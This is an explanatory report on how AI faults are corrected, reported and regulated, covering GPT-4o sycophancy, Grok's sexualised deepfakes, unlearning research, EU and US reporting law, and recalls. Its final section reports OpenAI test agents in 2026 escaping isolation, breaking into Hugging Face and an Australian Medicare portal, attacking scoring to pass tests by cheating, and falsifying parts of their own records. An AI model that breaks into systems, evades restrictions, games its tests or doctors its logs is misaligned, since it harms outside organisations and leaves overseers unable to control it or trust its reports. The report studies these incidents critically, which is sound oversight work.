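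To roll back a model, a developer has to have kept the old weights and the instructions and filters that went with them, and it needs enough computing capacity to run the old version for everyone. It also has to control the copies. If it has published the model's weights, it can release a better version but can't make people delete the old one. A rollback also brings back any faults the newer version had fixed, so the developer needs to know what those were.

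### Did the flattery return?

OpenAI's later figures suggest that sycophancy did decline. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 0.052 on OpenAI's sycophancy test, where lower is better, against 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early measurements of real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the most recent GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI designed the test and did the measuring, so these results are weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

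Sycophancy persisted in the industry. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. This is consistent with OpenAI's figures, because a model can flatter less than its predecessor but still more than a person would. In their experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers as better and placed more trust in the model that gave them. Companies that train models on users' approval therefore have a lasting incentive to let sycophancy return.

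When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that the new model was cold, and within days OpenAI gave paying users access to GPT-4o again. It also made GPT-5 warmer and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Some users may have missed GPT-4o's flattery, but others may have had good reasons to prefer its style. OpenAI's correction had to satisfy both groups.

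### The restrictions on Grok

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, built into the social network X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users got it to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes an analysis by the research group AI Forensics of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Just over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and about four-fifths of those people appeared to be women. An AI model judged that 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate figure of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

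X and xAI responded with a series of restrictions. On 9 January, they limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). This made users easier to identify but didn't stop subscribers from making the same images. TechSpot pointed out that non-paying users could still generate images in the separate Grok app, which did not post them publicly.

On 14 January the companies restricted Grok further. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that Grok's account on X would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. According to DW, X also blocked all users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear through Grok on X, but only where such images were illegal. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the editing block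 was not yet working.

Reuters then tested Grok, and NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent* reported the results. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another, told Grok that the people in them had not consented, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. From 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had also warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. On 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests.

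The rate fell from 82% to 67%, a drop of about 1.6 standard errors, so chance alone could explain it. Reuters could not tell whether the companies had changed anything between the two rounds, and the companies did not answer its questions about this. The reporters chose their prompts to probe the restrictions, so neither figure measures how often ordinary users got such images. They did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts.

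The restrictions had some effect. Reuters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualised images in such large numbers, and an image in a public post can harm its subject more than one that stays in a private chat. But the restrictions covered only some ways of using the tool. Subscribers could get past the first, and after the second the chatbot still produced such images when people prompted it elsewhere.

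Ofcom, the British media regulator, says that around January xAI also blocked the standalone Grok service from generating images of real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom gives no exact date, and Reuters was still obtaining sexualised images at the end of the month. After more pressure from Ofcom, xAI blocked people with British internet addresses from generating, viewing or sharing pornography with the standalone service's image tool. It also stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. A restriction based on users' location can satisfy one country's regulator without protecting people there whose photographs are uploaded by someone in another country.

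Blocking new images also does not remove existing ones. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. A company has to find and delete such images separately from correcting the model.

OpenAI had a recent version of GPT-4o without the worst of the fault, but xAI may have had no comparable version of Grok to restore. Vergnolle argues that xAI had removed Grok's safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Citing internal documents, she adds that xAI's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. X did not mention Grok in its three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. xAI and X could still have switched off image editing until they had better safeguards.

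Canada's privacy regulator recommended pausing Grok's image tool. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), published on 11 June, concluded that X and xAI had broken privacy law and launched the tool without proper safeguards. Commissioner Philippe Dufresne argued that a pause would give the companies a reason to fix the problem quickly, but they did not agree to one, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) reports that they rejected the findings, saying they had already removed illegal content and limited Grok's use. The commissioner cannot force them to comply.

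The British and European cases remain open. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and began a formal investigation a week later (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). By 14 October Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had met its duties on illegal content, but it had not issued a provisional finding. During the investigation it found that some accounts could see pornography on X without an age check, and X fixed this. The European Commission announced its own investigation on 26 January. In early December Vergnolle still treated the outcome as undecided.

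### Do editing and unlearning last?

Research so far gives little reason to rely on editing or unlearning alone, even though a correction made in the model's weights would seem to apply whichever app people use.

Many published results for editing were too favourable. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested edited models under conditions closer to ordinary use and found a success rate of 38.5%, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. The main reason for the gap was that earlier tests gave the model the correct preceding words at each step, so it only had to predict the next one. In ordinary use, the model has to produce the whole answer itself, and an early mistake can ruin the rest. The methods also failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row. An operator might safely correct a few facts this way, but using editing for routine maintenance could damage the model.

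Unlearned material can also come back. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget certain examples, which reduced accuracy on those examples to about 50%. Further training without those examples raised accuracy on them to nearly 100%. Image classifiers are much simpler than chatbots, but Deeb and Roger (2024) found something similar in language models in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* After further training, the models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

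These results suggest that unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. Hiding may be enough when a company runs the model itself and can test every update. It is much weaker protection once other people can download the weights and train the model further.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data may be more effective than adding safeguards afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the data before training a language model. The model resisted later attempts to teach it this knowledge more than ten times better than models with existing safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the filtered model could still use dangerous information that appeared in a prompt. Developers also can't apply this method to a deployed model without training a replacement.

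Changes to the weights can have surprising effects on other behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a narrow programming task with flawed answers. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. A developer who retrains a model to fix one behaviour should therefore test seemingly unrelated behaviour too, although the study was about bad training data and doesn't show that well-designed corrections commonly cause such damage.

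An output filter avoids some of these problems because later training doesn't change it, but a request that bypasses the filter reaches the uncorrected model. A company can combine a filter, to stop the harm immediately, with further training, to make it less common. It can then repeat the same tests on both after every update.

The data used for the next update can also undo a correction. Suppose the software firm retrains the fraud score to stop it from penalising irregular wages, and a year later retrains it again on the benefits office's past decisions. The caseworkers had stopped questioning the score, so the records list many honest delivery workers as cheats. The new version would learn to penalise irregular wages again unless the office corrected the records first.

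## What must companies report, and who can order a system fixed or withdrawn?

If a housing adviser notices that the benefits office's fraud score keeps flagging delivery workers, she can report this to the office, the software firm, a public database or a regulator. The office could stop using the score, but only a regulator could force the firm to correct it. In the European Union, some of the rules the regulator would enforce don't apply yet.

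### Reporting a fault voluntarily

The adviser could start with a public incident database, such as the AI Incident Database or the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. These databases collect accounts of harm, largely from the news. An entry might warn other offices that use the same software, but it would not oblige anyone to respond. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that reports can take weeks or months to reach a database, so the warning might also come late.

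Researchers who find a weakness before it hurts anyone usually report it privately through a disclosure scheme, so that the company can fix it before attackers learn of it. Many software companies run these schemes, but AI companies have adopted them unevenly. Of the 264 AI vendors studied in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), 64% had a disclosure channel, and only 18% explicitly recognised weaknesses specific to AI. Their policies concentrated on technical weaknesses, while the incidents that people report mostly concern harmful content.

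In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse images, which may be illegal for a researcher to keep, even as evidence. Many of the AI researchers they consulted did not know which reporting channels existed, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

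Some flaws affect several companies' models, and the person who finds one has to report it to each company separately. Longpre and others complained in 2025 that organisations could not easily exchange reports of AI flaws. The FLARE-AI form, which has six required fields, lets people send the same report to developers, security bodies and databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop it, so someone will probably read the reports, but no recipient has to fix anything.

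### Why incident counts don't measure harm

A rising number of incidents may mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate these three factors. An invented example shows why this matters:

| | First year | Second year |
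|---|---|---|
| Decisions the system makes | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Harms per 1,000 decisions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total harms | 100 | 200 |
| Share of harms that people report | 10% | 20% |
| Reported incidents | 10 | 40 |

Reports have quadrupled, but total harm has doubled and each decision is half as dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues would call this trend "mitigating", because harm per use is falling while use is growing. If harm per use were also rising, they would call the trend "escalating" and recommend an urgent response. A reader with only the last row of the table could not distinguish a mitigating trend from an escalating one.

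A single database entry can also cover one person or many thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged Americans to harm themselves, or had failed to discourage them. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people, so the other six must account for almost all of the 2025 estimate. Some of those six were reports of safety tests, in which nobody was at risk.

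The databases miss some kinds of harm more than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce an event that anyone reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that each incident may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The databases could easily miss the benefits office's fault for both reasons, because it consists of several hundred similar letters about stopped payments, and none of the letters is newsworthy.

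Companies' disclosures to investors provide little of the missing information. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the American securities regulator. The study excluded private companies because they don't file with the regulator. One of them, OpenAI, was linked to more incidents than any company that does file, except Google's owner, Alphabet.

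### From a serious incident to an order in the EU

The AI Act replaces some of this voluntary reporting with legal duties. The fraud score would probably count as high-risk, a class that includes AI used to decide access to essential services. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after sale.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. The Act defines these as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Wrongly stopping an honest household's rent support might fall into the last category, but only if the office had breached such a law. Mengesha and colleagues object that the definition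 leaves out many harms that are serious by common-sense standards.

The provider has to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73*, a compliance guide, the latest it can do so is:

- 15 days after learning of the incident, in most cases;
- 10 days if someone has died;
- 2 days if the incident is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

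Requiring a probable cause could delay or prevent reports about systems with several suppliers. In the invented payroll case, each company could honestly fail to see a link between its own change and the extra false flags.

The authority has seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*. Under Article 20, a provider should correct or withdraw a faulty system without waiting for an order. If the provider doesn't, the authority can use Article 79 to order it to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk and breaks the rules.

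The European Commission's AI Office supervises some AI systems instead of a national authority. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, gives the Office sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, and of AI that forms part of a very large online platform. Grok appears to qualify on both grounds, because xAI developed the model and X includes the chatbot.

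The AI Office can order a company to comply by a set date. It can also accept binding commitments from the company or withdraw its system from the market. A company that ignores an order can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, that would be up to €500,000 a day. The Office must first tell the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering, which protects the company but takes time.

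General-purpose models, which can serve many different uses, have separate rules. Under Article 55, providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses can be fined.

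### Which EU rules apply now

The Omnibus delayed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These are the current dates:

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Incident reports for general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Complaints about AI systems (Article 85) | Since 2 August 2026 |
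| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | From 2 December 2026 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) and the provider's duty to correct or withdraw (Article 20), for uses such as hiring and benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems (Articles 72 and 73) | Formally since 2 August 2026, but in doubt |

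The doubt about Articles 72 and 73 arises because the Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, while the European Commission's *Article 73* page places incident reporting in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats monitoring and reporting as already compulsory for AI in some regulated products. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, and it is hard to see how a provider can owe these duties before the law has classified any system as high-risk.

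When the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* described the position after the Omnibus, the Commission had published only a draft of the official guidance that might have settled the point. By then, only a limited number of member states had told the Commission which national body to contact.

The benefits office might have even longer to comply. Most of the new rules don't apply to high-risk systems already in use when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the office leaves its score unchanged, these duties might not apply for almost four years. A major correction could make them apply sooner, which gives the firm a reason to prefer a small patch to a thorough redesign.

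### What happens to a complaint

Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the AI Act can complain to an authority under Article 85, so the adviser doesn't have to wait for the firm to report itself. For systems within the AI Office's remit, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* has an online form in any official EU language. Complainants must identify themselves, describe the alleged breach and name the country where it happened, and they then receive a reference number.

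The fraud score isn't based on a general-purpose model, so the adviser's complaint would belong with a national authority. If she sent it to the AI Office, the Office would tell her that it was outside its remit and might forward it with her consent. If she complained about a system within its remit, the Office would not have to tell her what it decided, because Article 85 requires authorities to take complaints into account but not to answer them. The GDPR, by contrast, requires authorities to inform complainants of progress and the outcome.

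National authorities get better treatment than complainants. When a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate a company, the Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act. The Office must publish its decisions against companies, so a complainant might learn the result from the news, but she might hear nothing if the Office decides not to investigate.

An engineer at the software company could also use the whistleblower tool that the AI Office opened in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports from employees, contractors, shareholders and others with a professional connection to companies the Office oversees (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* adds that whistleblowers can follow their report's progress and answer questions through a secure inbox without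 revealing who they are. The same kind of inbox would help people outside the company, who often have less evidence and may need to add to it later.

A third channel is for businesses that build on another company's general-purpose model. They can complain that the model's provider has broken its duties, for example by withholding information they need. A hospital supplier could use this channel if it suspected a fault in the model its product is built on, but a patient could not.

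### California and New York

Two American states require incident reports from the developers of the most advanced models. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, after negotiations brought it closer to California's law.

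| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Broadly the same |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
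| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

Both definitions are narrow. In California, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The fraud score would therefore certainly fall outside the law, and an AI agent that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone might too.

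New York's shorter deadline could bring help sooner, but a developer may know very little after three days. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the state asks for only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public will also be able to submit reports.

Neither law creates a procedure for recalling a model. The states' attorneys general can seek penalties from developers that break the rules, but people harmed by a model cannot sue under the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York may accept reports made under a federal law instead of its own. That could matter if Congress passes the national law the Trump administration wants in place of separate state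 rules.

### Recalls of medical devices and cars

Older safety laws give regulators stronger powers over AI in physical products. In the United States, medical device manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, and 10 working days to report a correction made to reduce a health risk. Most recalls are voluntary, but the Food and Drug Administration can order one if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. Recalls often involve repairing a device in place, so a software update can count as one.

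Carmakers must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect, and they must fix the defect free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall.

One AI example involves the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of one driving around a stopped school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo identified a software fault that made its cars slow or stop for a bus and then carry on. It updated the software on 17 November and claimed that the cars now handled such situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

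The school district in Austin, Texas, had its own evidence from cameras on its buses. In a letter described by The Robot Report, the district listed 19 times that Waymo vehicles had illegally passed its buses since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when pupils were arriving or leaving.

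Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that all of them had already received the new software, so the filing did not change how they drove. More incidents followed in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation on 23 January. By then the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026). The NTSB looks for causes and recommends improvements, but it cannot order a recall.

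The update may have helped. The district's count rose by only four between its letter and late January, but school holidays meant fewer bus journeys in that period. Measuring any improvement would require knowing how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus before and after the update. When the NTSB began its investigation, nobody outside Waymo had shown that the fault was fixed.

Waymo's recall was unusually easy to carry out because the company owned every car and could update them all remotely, much as a company can replace a chatbot that it runs itself. But the update reached every car before anyone had independently established that it worked. Regulators track how many products receive a remedy, which made sense when the remedy was a new brake part that engineers could test on a bench. For software that has to recognise a school bus in traffic, regulators also need to count failures after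 the update. The Austin district could count them because it had cameras that Waymo did not control.

### The ban on Rite Aid's facial recognition

A regulator can sometimes stop a company from using an AI system without needing a law about AI. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the technology produced thousands of false matches and that staff acted on them by following customers, searching them or calling the police. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

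The FTC faulted Rite Aid's conduct as well as the software, alleging that the company had failed to test the system's accuracy or train its staff properly, and had used poor-quality photographs. False matches were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. A better algorithm would not have fixed most of these problems, so banning the use made more sense than ordering improvements to the model.

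The order also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. Deletion prevents a company from continuing to benefit from data it should not have used. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier. If it had stopped by then, the order came long after most of the harm. The chain closed its last stores in October 2025, less than two years into the ban.

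### Should reporting be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory reporting is that companies hold evidence nobody else can get. Public databases record what journalists notice, usually without technical detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts this with a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which called for companies to reconstruct the chain of events and analyse the root cause. According to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission also hopes reports will reveal risks early and allow quick action. Mengesha and colleagues point to aviation, nuclear power and medicine, where systematic reporting has helped improve safety.

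Companies object to the cost, and the Omnibus cites a heavier burden than expected as a reason for delay. Reporting a serious incident should cost little compared with the incident itself, but monitoring a system well enough to notice incidents can be expensive, especially for a small firm. A provider that monitors badly will also find fewer incidents to report, so a regulator that counts every report against the company would reward poor monitoring.

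Companies fear that a report will reveal trade secrets, show attackers a weakness or help someone sue them. Critics worry that the public will never see the reports, since the EU does not require authorities to publish them and neither California nor New York requires public disclosure of individual incidents. California's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The anonymity protects companies, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a particular product would learn little from the summary.

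Regulators could also receive more reports than they can read. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and one in a million leads to a serious harm that its provider can recognise. That provider alone would file 36,500 reports a year. If each investigator could handle two a week for 45 weeks, 50 investigators would handle 4,500. The rest might go unread, even though the company could truthfully say it had reported them.

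These objections are reasons to narrow the duty rather than drop it. Companies could report deaths and other grave incidents individually and send regular totals for the rest, along with figures on how much people use the system. A regulator could then tell whether incidents were rising because the system was getting worse or because more people were using it. For the fraud score, the regulator would need quarterly counts of households scored, payments stopped, appeals lodged and appeals won. Because appeals take a year, the count of appeals won would arrive too late to help the first households, so the regulator would also have to ask the office to recheck a random sample of its flags.

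## How did companies respond when their AI agents entered outside systems in 2026?

AI agents are systems that complete tasks by taking many actions on their own, such as searching the web or running programs. A company can report an incident only if it knows what its agents have done. In 2026 OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It took up to eight weeks to find that another of its agents had entered an Australian government website.

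According to OpenAI, both break-ins happened during testing, so no customer was running the agents. The Australian break-in came first, but OpenAI discovered it only because of the one at Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and the other was a research model OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities but meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages anyway, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they obtained passwords and some internal data from the company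 and downloaded four private collections of code.

The blogger Dubach writes that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, though it did not know whose. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

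OpenAI might have made the connection without Hugging Face's announcement, because it found the stolen credentials itself. But Hugging Face's records confirmed the suspicion, and a victim with poorer records might have been unable to confirm it.

### Three missed warnings

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that describes three earlier warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission.
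- On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and allowed testing to resume on 7 July.

The July response consisted largely of patches that got the tests running again but did not address the agents' habit of working together. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not recognised this habit. Wijk and colleagues' records show agents communicating again within about 20 hours of the restart.

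OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on them. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) welcomed the planned security improvements but found little self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. The 27 June decision most needs explaining, because staff had traced the alert to its source and still let the test run.

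Workload may be part of the explanation. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relays a Reuters account in which people familiar with OpenAI's procedures said that staff could not always keep up with the data that tests produced. They also said that OpenAI did not monitor its test systems by default.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the research model's family, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

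OpenAI then paused work more broadly. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, two days after the incident report came out.

Another agent got around its internet restrictions during training on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, so the company itself would decide when it was ready.

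The September incident shows that the summer's corrections did not eliminate the problem. The corrections may still have made such incidents less frequent, but the public doesn't have the rate per training run before and after them.

### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI invited three researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report, which they had not seen in advance. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

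The researchers could examine the logs only in OpenAI's offices. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days.

| What they could see | What was outside their remit |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, almost all from 7–13 July | Earlier incidents during training |
| More than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged | The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure |
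| OpenAI staff, who answered questions and retrieved data | How OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned corrections would work |

The researchers estimate that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Some agents had learned to falsify parts of their records. The researchers found this in about 7% of transcripts, always in small and obvious tests, but could not rule out tampering they had missed.

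OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings. The researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction judgements, but they stand by their conclusions.

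In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, says the review covered only a small part of what happened. He thinks the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure probably matters more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejects commercial secrecy as an excuse, because outsiders can inspect nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also have secrets. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use the experience to better support future investigations.

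Even this limited review improved the diagnosis. OpenAI describes the agents as looking online for the solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could pass by cheating. Hiding the solutions better would have left much of the problem in place. Both accounts cite impossible tasks as a factor, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets could not be broken into in the required way. Removing those tasks would repair that flaw in the test without changing the model.

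METR wants later investigations to go further and establish whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's corrections dealt with the causes, according to The Decoder. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching its records for similar incidents. It found that in June an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

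The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), it entered the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records, taken passwords, deleted anything or kept a way to get back in. These findings are mostly OpenAI's own, and the Australian government has not published the results of its review.

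OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, but OpenAI didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, at least 29 days later. By then, 83 days had passed since the agent got in (84 counting from the American date). The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. OpenAI had called the matter a "security vulnerability", and staff spent the next few days confirming that the weakness existed.

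The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but Services Australia's handling of the email added to it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The meeting could have been a chance to raise the break-in sooner, but its timing does not show that Altman knew about it.

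### The hearing and what followed

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted more facts before contacting those affected. Staff had also treated the break-in as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, he said in testimony covered by KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Waiting for more facts is understandable, because an early warning may be wrong, but Services Australia could have checked its own logs and closed the weakness while OpenAI kept investigating.

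Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify organisations even when its information was incomplete. In the week before the hearing, it had told the government of New South Wales within 48 hours about another break-in. He credited new alarms that go off during training if an agent uses the internet in an unauthorised way. This one prompt notice is encouraging, but OpenAI gave it while under intense scrutiny.

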